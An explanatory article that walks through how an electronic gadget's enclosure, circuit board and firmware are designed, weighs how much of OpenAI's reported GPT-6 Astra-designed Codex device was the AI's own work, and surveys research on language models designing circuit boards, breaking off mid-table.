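# OpenAI's November 2026 demonstration of a hardware device designed by AI

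## What has to be designed before an electronic gadget can be built?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in its post *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (3 November 2026) that its AI model GPT-6 Astra had designed a small device for talking to Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes software using programming tools over many steps. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (凤凰网, 2026), two employees ran the design work in under a week, and a contract manufacturer (a company that builds products to another company's design) made a small batch in under a month.

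A gadget of this kind has three parts to design. The enclosure is the case and the internal structure that holds everything in place. The printed circuit board, or PCB, is a thin, rigid sheet that carries the electronic components and the copper tracks connecting them. The firmware is software, stored in the device, that runs its hardware. In many companies, a mechanical engineer, an electronics engineer and a programmer share the work, each using separate design software. They then send the finished design to the factory as a set of files.

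A hypothetical example is a palm-sized device that plugs into a computer's USB port. The user holds down a button and speaks into a microphone, and a small light shows that the microphone is on.

### Requirements, form and enclosure

Design starts with requirements, a written list of what the device must do and within what limits. The example device must record speech clearly at arm's length, have a light that is visible in a bright room, and cost no more than an agreed sum. It must also draw its power from the USB cable, which saves a good deal of work because a battery would need a charging circuit and the designer would have to limit standby current. Teel (2026), in *21 Hardware Design Rules You Should NEVER Break*, describes a cheap, common voltage regulator that draws around 5 milliamps while the product does nothing. At that rate, a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery would last 1,000 ÷ 5 =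 200 hours, or about eight days, with everything else switched off.

Next comes the outer form, which includes how the device sits in the hand, where the thumb meets the button, which side the light faces, and where the cable leaves. These choices fix the positions of three electronic parts (the button, the light and the cable connector) before anyone has drawn a circuit.

The mechanical engineer then makes an exact model of the enclosure in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The example gadget probably needs two plastic shells, posts to hold the board, an opening for the USB socket, a window for the light, and a button cap that travels far enough to press the switch underneath. Each dimension has a nominal value and a tolerance, which is how much deviation from that value the designer will accept.

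The microphone makes the enclosure harder to design. Many small microphones take in sound through a port on their underside, and InvenSense's *Mounting Recommendations* explain that such a part requires a hole in the circuit board as well as one in the housing. A gasket, a soft seal that guides the sound, sits between the board and the housing. According to STMicroelectronics' *Gasket design for optimal acoustic performance in MEMS microphones*, the cavity formed by the case, gasket and board alters the microphone's frequency response, or how strongly it picks up low and high tones. Microchip's *Microphone Mechanical Design* warns that the gasket must have no air gaps, but that it can close off the microphone's hole if the case squeezes it too hard. It also warns that if the hole in the case is too small, the microphone picks up more sound from behind than from the front.

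### Components, schematic and board

Meanwhile, the electronics engineer chooses components, relying mainly on datasheets. In a datasheet, the manufacturer explains how a part works and gives its exact dimensions, the temperatures it tolerates and, often, a sample circuit. The central component in the example is a microcontroller, a chip that combines a small processor with pins for connecting buttons, lights and sensors.

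A microcontroller needs other parts around it to work. Raspberry Pi's *Hardware design with RP2350* (2026) describes the smallest practical board for the company's RP2350 microcontroller. The chip runs on 3.3 volts and 1.1 volts, but a USB cable supplies 5. A separate regulator lowers the 5 volts to 3.3, with a capacitor on each side, and a regulator inside the microcontroller produces the 1.1 volts with the help of an external coil and more capacitors. The board also has a crystal to keep time and a memory chip to store the firmware. More small capacitors close to the microcontroller's power pins filter out electrical noise and supply charge when the chip suddenly draws more current. The example would add a microphone, a switch, and a light-emitting diode (LED) with its resistor.

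The choice of parts also depends on what is in stock. *Designing and assembling my first PCB* (2026), a programmer's account of making a small temperature-sensor board, reports that the sensor was out of stock at several shops, with a wait of months.

The engineer records the circuit in a schematic, a diagram that shows the components and how they connect, but not their physical positions. For the light, the schematic joins a pin of the microcontroller to a resistor, the resistor to the LED, and the LED to ground. The resistor limits the current. If the pin supplies 3.3 volts and the LED takes up about 2, a resistor of 1,000 ohms lets through (3.3 − 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0013 amps, which is enough for a modest indicator. The software derives a netlist from the schematic, which lists the electrical connections the board must make. The engineer also assigns each component a footprint, the pattern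 of copper pads that matches its pins.

To lay out the physical board in KiCad, a widely used open-source program for designing circuit boards, the designer draws the board's outline as a single closed line and brings in the footprints from the schematic. The next step is placement, or positioning the footprints. The socket, button and light go where the case requires, the small capacitors go beside the power pins they serve, and most other parts go wherever they keep the connections short and untangled. The designer then draws the copper tracks, which is called routing. A simple board has copper on both faces, so a track that has to cross another can pass to the other side through a via, a metal-lined hole. Designers often fill the remaining space with copper joined to ground, which gives current an easier path than a thin track would.

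### Firmware and the factory files

The firmware for the example sets up the USB connection, detects button presses, reads the microphone and switches the light. Its source code gives the number of the pin each of these parts uses. Programmers usually start before the board is finished, using a development board, a ready-made circuit with the same or a similar chip and easy access to its pins. The programmer in *Designing and assembling my first PCB* had a bought sensor module communicating with such a board before designing a replacement for the module.

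The bill of materials lists every part needed to build one unit. KiCad can generate the list of electronic parts from the schematic, but somebody has to add the shells, screws, gasket and cable. The rest of the package depends on the factory. KiBot, a program that produces manufacturing files from KiCad projects, can produce most of the board files listed in the table below. The files for the case and the firmware come from other software.

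| File | What it contains | What the factory does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gerber files | The shape of each layer of the board, including copper, protective coating and printed labels | Makes the bare board |
| Drill file | The position and size of every hole | Drills the board |
| Bill of materials | Every part in one unit, with quantities | Buys the parts |
| Pick-and-place file | The position and rotation of each component | Programs the machine that sets components on the board |
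| Case models and drawings | Exact shapes, with dimensions and tolerances | Prints, cuts or moulds the case |
| Firmware image | The finished program in the chip's own code | Loads it onto each unit |

A bare board is cheap. The temperature-sensor board cost its designer under $10 and arrived from China in two to three weeks.

### How one change spreads

Real design work is less orderly than the sequence given here, because a decision at one stage often reopens an earlier one. Suppose the example device's cable gets in the way of the user's wrist, so the designer moves the USB socket from the short edge to the long one. The firmware stays the same, but the opening in the case has to move, and so may a post that stands where the socket has to go. The board's outline changes because the socket must reach the edge. The power tracks and the pair of USB data lines need new routes, which may run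 through the spot reserved for the microphone, and the microphone cannot move without a new hole in the case.

A second socket, such as one for headphones, can cause radio interference. If the two cables leave from opposite edges, electrical noise in the board's ground copper creates a small voltage between them, and they radiate like the two arms of an antenna. Teel explains that a few millivolts can be enough to fail a radio emissions test. Drawings of the case don't show this problem, but connector positions are usually fixed during enclosure design, before anyone lays out the board.

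Choosing another chip affects a different set of files. Raspberry Pi's older RP2040 and its RP2350A both measure 7 by 7 millimetres and have 30 general-purpose connections, but the RP2040 has 56 pins and the RP2350A has 60, so the newer chip does not fit the older one's footprint. Its internal regulator also has five pins instead of two and requires the extra coil and capacitors. A designer who swaps one chip for the other redraws part of the schematic, replaces the footprint, reroutes the tracks and updates the bill of materials. The programmer checks every pin number and rebuilds the firmware for the new chip. Even replacing an older Micro-USB socket with USB-C means adding resistors to the circuit, according to a tutorial from the parts distributor DigiKey, and cutting a differently shaped opening.

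Software helps with some of these links. KiCad can carry changes from the schematic to the board and back, but only when the designer gives the command. It can also export the board as a 3D model for the mechanical engineer to place inside the CAD model of the case. But unless a team has built a tool to transfer the pin numbers into the firmware, a programmer copies them from the schematic by hand.

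### What software can check, and what it cannot

Design software can find many mistakes before anyone pays for a board. The electrical-rule check examines the schematic for unconnected pins, power outputs joined to each other, and power inputs that nothing feeds. It does not simulate the circuit and, according to KiCad's guide, "cannot make sure that the design in the schematic will work". It also raises false alarms. In the guide's practice circuit of a battery, a resistor and an LED, the check reports that nothing drives the supply lines, and the designer has to add a marker to show that the battery does.

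Some errors also get through to manufactured boards. At FOSDEM (2026), a conference on open-source software, the electronics engineer Eve Redero described three personal mistakes that did. A misspelt connection name left one pin of a processor without power, which the team repaired with some difficulty. A wrong footprint could not be repaired, and the factory's solution was to remake the whole board. On a serial link, Redero crossed the transmit and receive lines on two different pages of the schematic. The second crossing cancelled the first and connected transmitter to transmitter, so nobody could load or debug the firmware.

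KiCad has rules that might have caught all three errors. The simplest rule would have missed the misspelt name, because a capacitor on the same line made the name count as connected, but the rule about unpowered inputs would have flagged it. The footprint rule is off by default. KiCad reports the crossed lines as an error only if the designer has marked the transmitting pins as outputs. How much the check catches therefore depends heavily on how carefully someone has described the parts.

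The design-rule check compares the copper in the board layout with the netlist and with set limits, such as the minimum gap between tracks. In KiCad's tutorial, nudging one resistor into an area of ground copper produces six violations. The limits should match the chosen board maker's capabilities, since the factory may not be able to make a layout that passes under looser limits.

For firmware, the corresponding step is compilation, which translates the programmer's text into instructions for the chip. The compiler rejects undefined names and syntax errors, but it accepts a program that switches on pin 18 when the light is connected to pin 19, or one that freezes once a week when a sensor stops responding.

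Other faults show up only, or much more reliably, in a built unit. The plug may fit the socket, but its plastic grip may hit the case. A regulator that stays cool on an open bench may run hot inside a closed shell. A recording shows whether the gasket seals, and someone has to press the button to judge how it feels. Simulation can estimate some of this in advance, but only for effects that someone included in the model.

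Raspberry Pi's engineers ran into that limit with the RP2350. Their regulator misbehaved on some boards because the magnetic field of a small coil beside it disturbed a nearby capacitor, depending on which way round the coil sat. Neither rule check tests for this kind of problem. Engineers normally ignore the direction of such a coil, and suppliers delivered them unmarked and in random orientations. The team found the cause by experimenting over many versions of the board, then had a supplier produce a coil with a dot on one end.

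### Prototype and production design

A prototype is built to test a design, and it can work well even when the design is far from ready for mass production. An engineer with five prototypes can fix mistakes by hand, such as by filing an opening wider or soldering on a wire to correct a circuit. The temperature-sensor designer got round the shortage by taking the missing part off a shop-bought module. A production design has to give the same result in thousands of units, made with different batches of parts and handled by people who did not design it. The case often moves from 3D printing to injection moulding, in which molten plastic hardens in a metal mould. Clips that closed well on the printed version may then need new dimensions, and a recess that hooks around the metal can stop the part from coming out. The board also needs test points, which are bare copper pads that a factory's spring-loaded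 pins can touch. A prototype works without them, but Teel points out that adding them later requires a new version of the board. OpenAI's device was still a prototype in November 2026, and 凤凰网 reported that it would need several more rounds of review and changes before production.

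## What did OpenAI show, and how much of the design was the AI's work?

OpenAI presented the device as the first example in a post about engineering in general, which opens by describing models that "help engineers design, simulate, and build physical products". The post then covers OpenAI's own hardware teams, test scores and partner companies. The details of the project come mainly from 凤凰网's 4 November report on the post.

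*OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, summarises the post. *GPT-6 Astra diseñó hardware en una semana* (Blanco, 2026), on a web-hosting company's blog, relies on a report by the news site The Decoder. All three accounts are based on OpenAI's own statement, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the device. None mentions an outside engineer or reviewer who has examined one.

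### Purpose and timetable

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI wanted to see whether it could create a device without anyone directly editing the design, as a test of Astra's multimodal and computer-use abilities. A multimodal model takes in images as well as text, and computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Hardware design calls for both, because a misplaced screw post is easier to notice in a picture of the case than in a list of coordinates, and the work is spread over several design programs.

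OpenAI emphasized computer use when it released Astra, the first GPT-6 model, on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports the company's claim that Astra was significantly better than earlier language models at controlling computers. OpenAI's videos showed the model formatting legal documents in a word processor and navigating the website of the Texas motor-vehicle department. The company also showed 3D models that Astra had made, including a circuit board and a car transmission. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra works directly inside software rather than only recommending the next step to a person. The hardware project extended this work from single files to a complete product, whose files also had to fit together.

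The finished device lets a user converse with Codex. Blanco describes it as a voice interface, so the user doesn't need a keyboard. The Chinese reports are less specific. 凤凰网 uses a word for dialogue and IT之家 uses one for interaction, though both probably mean speech. None of the three reports gives the device's dimensions, lists its buttons and lights, or explains how it connects to a computer.

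The two employees, members of OpenAI's hardware team, did the design as a side project, in their spare time according to IT之家. The design stage took under a week and the manufacturing stage under a month. 凤凰网's headline gives one week for a prototype, but its article gives that time for the design alone. IT之家's headline gives a week for the drawings and a month for the samples.

The week measures calendar time. Two people working in their spare time might have put in ten hours each or forty, and Astra could have kept working while they slept or did their regular jobs. There is also no comparison with the same two people designing the device without Astra, so the figure shows that the work was fast but not how much time the model saved.

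The month is weaker evidence about Astra. The hobbyist's bare temperature-sensor board took two to three weeks to arrive from China, with no AI involved, and it is not unusual to get a small batch of assembled prototypes in under a month. The month does show that the manufacturer ended up with files it could build from. Producing such files is a real hurdle for a design of this kind, although a factory will also build a board that does not work.

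The reports do not give dates for the design week. If it began after Astra's public release, a week and a month would fit easily into the 61 days between the release and the announcement. OpenAI's staff may also have used the model before its public release.

### What Astra did in each part of the design

凤凰网 writes that OpenAI used "GPT-6" to determine what the device had to do and "Astra" to design it. Astra was the first GPT-6 model, so both names very probably refer to the same system here. If so, Astra's contribution started before any drawing, with decisions that a product manager or senior engineer would usually make. How many of those decisions Astra made depends on what the employees had already specified. A request for "a small device for talking to Codex" would leave nearly everything open, while a page of functions, dimensions and preferred parts would leave little.

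Astra then developed the device's appearance, drawing on OpenAI's recent work with the keyboard maker Work Louder and on design elements from games and toys. The outer shape determines where some of the electronic parts go, so choosing it also limits the board the model has to design later.

Astra designed the enclosure and the internal structure that holds the components in place. The internal structure is harder to design because its posts and ribs have to match the holes and edges of a circuit board that may not exist yet. The reports do not mention how many pieces the case has, what it is made of, or whether the pieces clip or screw together.

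Astra chose the electronic components and designed the circuit board to fit inside the case, including where the parts went and how they were connected. This goes beyond what OpenAI had claimed at Astra's release. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) describes that earlier claim as the design of complete boards in KiCad "starting from a provided schematic". A schematic already specifies the components, but in the November project Astra had to choose them, and a poor choice can ruin a board even if it passes every layout check.

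It would help to know where Astra's circuit came from, but the accounts do not identify any of its components. Human engineers often copy manufacturers' sample circuits, for good reason. A board that combines three published circuits is still a legitimate design, but it is less demanding to design than one with an unusual power supply or a radio antenna.

For the last of the four parts, Astra designed the user interface and generated the firmware and the software integration that connects the device to Codex. This part is the closest to what such models do every day, since coding agents routinely write programs and Codex is OpenAI's own service. It is also where mistakes in the other parts show up.

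Blanco points out that a single model took on all the roles this work normally passes through. The detail about fitting the board into the case suggests that Astra handled at least one of the dependencies that usually make mechanical and electronics engineers send files back and forth. It is unclear from the reports whether Astra planned ahead for the fit or reached it after several attempts in which the board and case collided.

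### The keypad that came before

Astra used the Codex Micro, which OpenAI made with Work Louder, as a reference. The Codex Micro is a macro pad, a small keypad whose keys trigger commands the user assigns. It is OpenAI's first branded hardware, released on 15 July 2026 for $230. OpenAI's product page calls it a "command center for agentic work" (quoted in Gil, 2026, *OpenAI Just Launched Its First Hardware Product*).

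DesignWanted's *How does a digital company do industrial design?* describes a pad with 13 mechanical switches, a joystick, a rotary dial and a touch sensor in a polycarbonate and aluminium body. It connects over Bluetooth or USB-C. One set of keys lights up to show whether each Codex agent is idle, thinking, running or waiting for the user. Another set sends frequent replies such as accept and reject. The joystick starts common tasks, and the dial adjusts how much reasoning the agent does.

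*OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that the keys can also be used for push-to-talk, so OpenAI was already selling a keypad that let programmers speak to Codex by pressing a key. DesignWanted lists no microphone among the keypad's parts, so the computer presumably did the recording. A dedicated talking device is a small step from that keypad, whether the AI or a person proposed it.

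The people who designed the Codex Micro also built on earlier work. Its chassis comes directly from Work Louder's Creator Micro line, which already had mechanical keys, a joystick, dials and touch control. DesignWanted compares the project to a limited edition that uses another company's manufacturing, with OpenAI relying on a team that had spent years refining its approach. In the November project, OpenAI had no such design partner, and Astra did the kind of engineering that Work Louder had supplied for the Codex Micro.

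How much Astra could borrow from the Codex Micro depends on the form in which it received the reference. Photographs would show the keypad's proportions, colours and general style. CAD files would provide much more detail, including wall thicknesses, the positions of posts and openings, and clearances that had already worked in production. 凤凰网 mentions the keypad only in connection with the appearance, which suggests Astra received photographs or a description, but OpenAI had commissioned the keypad and might well have had the files. It is also unclear from the report whether employees gave Astra the keypad, the games and the toys as references or Astra found them itself.

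Blanco notes that the new device, unlike the Codex Micro, has no announced price or launch date. It is also separate from the consumer product that OpenAI is developing with former Apple designer Jony Ive. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) describes that product as a speaker with moving parts.

### Does "no direct human edits" mean "independently"?

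OpenAI's condition concerned direct edits to the design, so a project can meet it while people stay closely involved. That makes it narrower than the claim in headlines that the AI designed the device "independently".

A direct edit ordinarily means a change that a person makes in a design file, such as dragging a socket to a new position or retyping a line of firmware. Telling Astra to move the socket is not a direct edit, and neither is rejecting a draft, choosing one of several, or pasting in an error message and asking for a fix. OpenAI's employees could have done all of these daily and still met the condition.

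The amount of engineering in such a request can vary widely. Suppose that on the palm-sized USB device from earlier, the plug's plastic grip hits the case before the plug is fully in. An employee might tell Astra only that the cable does not fit, explain that the grip is hitting the case, or ask for an opening 13 millimetres wide with a recess 1.5 millimetres deep. Astra would make the change after any of these requests, and the number of human edits would stay at zero. But with the vague complaint, Astra has to find the fault, work out the cause and choose a remedy. An employee who gives exact dimensions has already done that work, so Astra only operates the CAD program.

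Requiring every correction to go through the model still makes sense for what OpenAI wanted to test. If an engineer repairs a track by hand, nobody can tell from the finished board that the model got it wrong. Under this condition, the model must at least be able to open the file, make the change and leave the rest intact. That is a fair test of computer use, but it was not designed to measure how much guidance Astra needed and does not do so.

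The two employees also belonged to a hardware team. Their professions are not public, but people who design hardware for a living notice things that a layperson would miss, and even a brief objection from them may draw on years of experience. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer with no engineering background would get from the same model in the same week.

The table divides the project into tasks. "Open" marks a task for which the three accounts do not name who did it.

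| Task | Who did it | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | OpenAI decided to run the test | Whether the employees or Astra proposed a device for Codex |
| Setting the requirements | Astra | What the employees had specified beforehand, and whether they overruled anything |
| Prompting | Open, presumably the two employees | How many prompts they wrote and how technical these were |
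| Judging the results | Open | Whether people inspected each file, and how far Astra checked its own work |
| Asking for changes | Open | How often, and in how much detail |
| Editing the design files | Astra, under the condition of the test | Whether the condition held until the files reached the factory |
| Ordering the prototypes | Open | Who chose the manufacturer, answered its questions and approved the order |
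| Building the prototypes | A contract manufacturer | Its name, the number of units, and whether OpenAI's staff did any of the assembly |
| Testing the prototypes | Open | Who tested them, how, and with what result |

The entry on editing also needs care, because 凤凰网 only implies that the employees made no direct edits. It reports that OpenAI set out to test whether AI could design the device without such edits, and then describes the finished device, but it does not separately state that the employees kept to this rule. IT之家 does not mention the rule.

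Blanco casts some doubt on it, cautioning that "designed from scratch" does not mean that nobody touched the final file, and placing several rounds of review between the design and the final prototype. But Blanco later writes that Astra reached this stage without direct human assistance, which is hard to reconcile with the caution. The two Chinese reports instead describe the rounds of review as work still needed before the device could go into production. Their version is more likely, because they summarise OpenAI's post while Blanco summarises another outlet's summary of it. The timing matters because revisions made before the prototypes would raise the question of who made them, whereas later revisions wouldn't affect what Astra did in that week.

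If people did design work that no one thought to report, it was most likely during the handover to the factory. Board manufacturers often send questions back before they start, for example about a hole that is too close to an edge or a part that is out of stock, and the answers can change the design. Astra did not always allow for the manufacturer's limits, so the manufacturer probably had questions. An OpenAI employee could have passed them on to Astra, answered them by email, or let the factory adjust its own copy of the files. Either of the last two could have changed the product without anyone at OpenAI opening a design program.

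On this evidence, Astra can be credited with making the files for the case, the board and the firmware, which would be a substantial achievement even with a good deal of coaching. People started the project, and a human-run company built the result. In between, OpenAI's employees could have made anywhere from a slight to a considerable share of the decisions. The word "independently" implies that their share was slight, but OpenAI's condition doesn't establish that.

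### What would show how much help Astra had

All three accounts omit the prompts, the number of attempts, the design files, the cost and the test results, each of which would affect a different part of the claim.

A complete record of the employees' prompts would be the best evidence of how independently Astra worked. It would show whether the employees set goals or dictated dimensions, and how many faults Astra found unprompted and how many a person had to point out. Twenty short messages in a week would strongly support the headlines, while several hundred detailed ones would suggest that Astra's role was closer to that of a very fast draughtsman.

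The number of attempts matters because people can pick the best of many results. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra produces a buildable board in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, someone who lets it try ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one buildable board, and someone who lets it try twenty times has about an 88 percent chance. The final board would look equally good whether it came from the first attempt or the twentieth, but a user who can't tell a good board from a bad one could rely only on the success rate of a single attempt. The number of tries is public for another Astra demonstration. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The impressive painting came after five iterations.

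Outside engineers could judge the quality of the work if they had the design files. They could run the electrical-rule and design-rule checks, look up the components, place the board inside the case on screen, and see how closely the circuit follows a manufacturer's sample design. They can't run these checks on the technical drawing of a prototype enclosure that OpenAI included in its post. If the files came with a log of every change and who made it, the log would be direct evidence of human edits, and better than any later description by the people involved.

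The cost includes at least the computing that Astra used, the two employees' hours, and the manufacturer's bill. The computing may have been expensive even though the design took only a week, because the model may have run for most of that time, perhaps in several copies at once, and OpenAI's staff may have had more computing available than an ordinary customer would pay for. Without figures for these costs, it is impossible to tell whether a small company could repeat the project for the price of a freelance engineer, or for much more or much less. The figures would not change the answer on who designed the device, but they bear on OpenAI's broader message that such models speed up engineering, because only some teams would spend far more money to save a week.

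Test results would show whether the design was any good. 凤凰网 describes a device that people can use to talk to Codex, so at least some of the prototypes presumably worked. But the accounts don't cover how many worked, whether they worked when first plugged in, how well the device picks up a voice across a desk, or whether it still runs after a day in a warm room. An employee may also have fixed a board by soldering on a wire, which would point to a flaw in the circuit even if nobody edited the design files. Six days after OpenAI's post, its competitor Anthropic was more specific about devices designed by its own model. *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

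## How can a language model design a case, a circuit board and firmware?

Factories make cases and circuit boards from design files, which a language model can produce in two ways. It can write a program that constructs the part or circuit when it runs, or it can operate a CAD program through the screen, with its text converted into mouse movements and key presses. Either way, ordinary software works out the exact geometry. An agent can also combine the two methods, for example by writing a script for the case and then looking at a picture of the result.

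### Writing code that builds the case

CadQuery is a free library for the programming language Python. Users give a part's dimensions and list operations, such as making a block or cutting a hole, and the library calculates the part's surfaces.

Suppose the palm-sized USB device from earlier has a board of 50 by 30 millimetres. The case needs a clearance of 0.5 millimetres on each side, so that the board drops in, and walls 2 millimetres thick. Its length and width must therefore exceed the board's by 2 × (0.5 + 2) = 5 millimetres, which gives an outer footprint of 55 by 35 millimetres. In CadQuery, the lower half of the case could look like this:

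```python
import cadquery as cq

board_length = 50      # all dimensions in millimetres
board_width = 30
clearance = 0.5
wall = 2
height = 12

outer_length = board_length + 2 * (clearance + wall)   # 55
outer_width = board_width + 2 * (clearance + wall)     # 35

case = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(outer_length, outer_width, height)
    .faces(">Z")
    .shell(-wall)
)
```

The final lines make a solid block, select its top face and hollow out the block from there, leaving a cavity of 51 by 31 millimetres.

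If the circuit needs more room and the board grows to 60 millimetres, the model changes one number and runs the program again. The case becomes 65 by 35 millimetres, and the wall thickness and clearance stay the same.

The opening for the USB socket is easier to get wrong. CadQuery centres the block on the origin, so the end wall of the original case lies between 25.5 and 27.5 millimetres from the centre. A cutting block 4 millimetres deep, centred at 26.5, goes through it. In the longer case, the wall lies between 30.5 and 32.5 millimetres, so a cutter still at 26.5 misses it. The program runs without an error but produces a case with no USB opening. If the model had written the cutter's position as `outer_length / 2 - wall / 2`, the cutter would have moved to 31.5 with the wall. The posts that hold the board have the same weakness. Changing a dimension in code-generated CAD therefore updates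 only the dimensions and positions that the model defined in terms of it.

Some companies already sell AI tools for hardware design. *Flux adds AI tools for 3D-printable PCB enclosures* (Mitra, 2026) reports that users of the design service Flux can describe a case in words and update it when the board changes.

Circuits can also be written as code that names components and connects their pins, using tools such as SKiDL and Atopile. Anthropic's model Claude drafts schematics in Zener, an open-source language from the board maker Diode Computers, according to Ur Rehman in *Teaching Claude To Design Circuit Boards That Ship*. Code suits language models because, as King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *pcbGPT*, software is abundant in training data and developers tune many models specifically for programming. Circuit boards are much less common in training data, and developers tune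 far fewer models to design them.

### Operating KiCad and FreeCAD through the screen

In computer use, the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. It then receives a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. This works even with programs that have no scripting language, and it lets the model see the same warnings and drawings that a person would.

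The model has to click small targets, since a CAD window may contain a hundred icons. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9 percent. Astra still missed about one target in fourteen, but in real work a model can often detect a wrong click from the next screenshot and undo it.

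In one of two engineering examples of computer use that OpenAI showed in September 2026, Astra worked in KiCad from a schematic it had been given, placing the components and routing the board. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) describes the published clip as a 15-second condensed playback of a run that lasted 2 minutes and 54 seconds. That is very fast for work through a screen. If each action took two seconds, which is only a guess, Astra had time for 87 actions, and drawing a single track by hand usually takes several. Either the board was small or some actions completed many steps at once, for instance by running a script inside KiCad.

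The other example was a car transmission, which Axios describes as an animated model made in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and Blender, a 3D graphics program. A transmission is a harder test of spatial arrangement than a two-piece case. For example, two meshing gears with working diameters of 40 and 60 millimetres need shafts exactly 50 millimetres apart, and every further gear adds another such constraint. But animation software can turn each gear at a set speed even if the teeth pass through one another. The animation is therefore good evidence that Astra can build a complicated assembly in CAD, but little evidence that the transmission would run.

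Quilter sells a competing tool for board layout, so it has an interest in finding fault with the KiCad demonstration, but it calls the demonstration the strongest computer-use result any lab has shown on electronics. Its main objection is to OpenAI's description of the board as a "manufacturable PCB". A board that a factory can make may still perform badly. For example, current that flows out along a track returns through the ground copper, and a gap in that copper forces the current to detour, which can cause interference. A board with this fault can have every connection in place and pass the design-rule check. Quilter argues that generating a KiCad file does not involve calculating what the circuit will do, so a model also needs separate simulation software and has to interpret the results correctly.

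Working through the screen also has drawbacks that code avoids. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) lists three: pixels only approximate the exact positions of things, cursor control is unreliable, and drawing the screen after every step takes time. The paper was written in July, before Astra's release, and Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro score suggests that cursor control is now less of a problem. A model can also get round the loss of precision by typing coordinates into a dialog box instead of dragging a part into position. The delay remains, and it adds up over thousands of steps.

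### From datasheets to a netlist

Whichever method it uses, an agent designs a board in a loop. It reads datasheets, writes the schematic, derives the netlist, places the components, routes the tracks and runs the checks. It then reads the errors and goes back to the step that caused them.

The system pcbGPT, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the sensor maker Bosch Sensortec, covers the loop up to the netlist. The user describes a circuit in ordinary language, and a language model divides it into functional blocks, such as a power supply and a sensor. For each block, the model searches the component library of the local KiCad installation for exact part names, pin descriptions and possible footprints. Without this search, the model could easily name a part that doesn't exist or give a real one the wrong pins.

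Next, King and colleagues' software turns every page of the datasheet into an image, since much of the information is in diagrams, and also extracts the text. A model reads up to 45 pages at a time and summarises what each pin does, which supporting parts the chip needs and how the manufacturer recommends connecting it. The software then merges the summaries. If it cannot read a datasheet, it reports the component as unavailable, and the designing model can choose another part.

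The model now writes the circuit as Python code. The software can derive the netlist directly from that code. For the light on the example device, it contains three nets:

| Net | Connected pins |
|---|---|
| LED_DRIVE | Microcontroller GPIO 18, resistor pin 1 |
| LED_POWER | Resistor pin 2, LED positive pin |
| GROUND | LED negative pin, microcontroller ground |

Before accepting the circuit, pcbGPT runs the code, which exposes mistakes such as a pin that does not exist. It then checks the structure against fixed rules, and a second AI agent judges whether the circuit is likely to do what the user asked. pcbGPT sends any problems back to the designing model, which tries again until the circuit passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

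King and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks typical of small connected and wearable devices. With the best language model, the system succeeded on the first attempt 90 percent of the time. It solved all the basic and easy tasks, 91 percent of the medium ones and 72 percent of the hard ones. Given five attempts, it solved every task at least once.

A design counted as successful if it agreed with a reference circuit, the required components and the specified connections, and nobody had to build the board. The success rate for a complete product may also be lower than 72 percent. If a device contained three hard circuits, and each succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of getting all three right the first time would be 0.72³, or about 37 percent. King and colleagues describe the output as a useful first draft that still needs an expert's review.

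The second AI agent substitutes for simulation. Engineers can simulate many analogue circuits, but manufacturers often provide no simulation model for a microcontroller, a digital sensor or a radio module. A mistake in how these parts work together may therefore go unnoticed until somebody builds a prototype.

### Placing the components

Next, the model has to position every component. The case fixes some positions, and the only real way to judge the others is to try routing the board. If the last few tracks don't fit, the cause may be a chip that the model should have rotated 90 degrees at the start.

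Quilter expects language models to do badly at board layout, because a model that finishes placement before it starts routing treats the two as separate problems. It cites a KiCad forum user who called placement "the hard problem" and noted that older automatic routers coped acceptably with well-placed boards. An agent can avoid this by returning to placement when routing fails, but the two routing studies below do not test that, since every component stays where a human designer or a board generator put it. The KiCad demonstration did include placement, but only on one board, which OpenAI chose. Placement therefore has the least public evidence of any step, although it determines much of how difficult routing will be.

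### Why routing is hard, and how rule checks help

Routing looks simpler in a picture than in a board file, which stores each piece of track as a line of numbers. One line might describe a track from (10, 10) to (30, 10), and another, hundreds of lines later, a track from (20, 5) to (20, 15). The two tracks cross at (20, 10), which makes a short circuit if they carry different signals on the same layer, but the crossing can only be found by comparing both lines. A board with 200 pieces of track has 19,900 pairs that could conflict, and a track can also come too close to a pad, a hole or the edge of the board.

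A single mistake is enough to spoil a board. If a model got each connection right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a board of 30 connections without error about 55 percent of the time, but a board of 100 only about 13 percent of the time. In practice, connections also get harder to route as the board fills, because each new track leaves less space for later ones.

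Models also have few good circuit board layouts to learn from. Quilter points out that companies keep most professional layouts secret, so public collections lean towards hobby projects. These collections rarely show a faulty board next to its corrected version, which is the kind of example a model would need.

PCBWorld, developed at LG AI Research, lets a language model route a circuit board without writing out the raw numbers for each track. The model calls functions in KiCad's own routing engine instead of using the screen. It chooses a net, starts at a pad, and asks KiCad to extend the track to a certain point or add a via. KiCad then draws the track within the design rules, going around obstacles or pushing other tracks aside. After every action, the model receives the exact state of the board and the results of the design-rule check, with a note if the action had no effect.

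Song and colleagues compared this step-by-step method with two that give the model no feedback. They used GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, on 99 small boards from real open-source projects. A board passed only if it had every connection and no rule violations. The figures are for the best of five attempts.

| How GPT-5.4 routed the board | Boards that passed | Connections completed | Rule violations per board |
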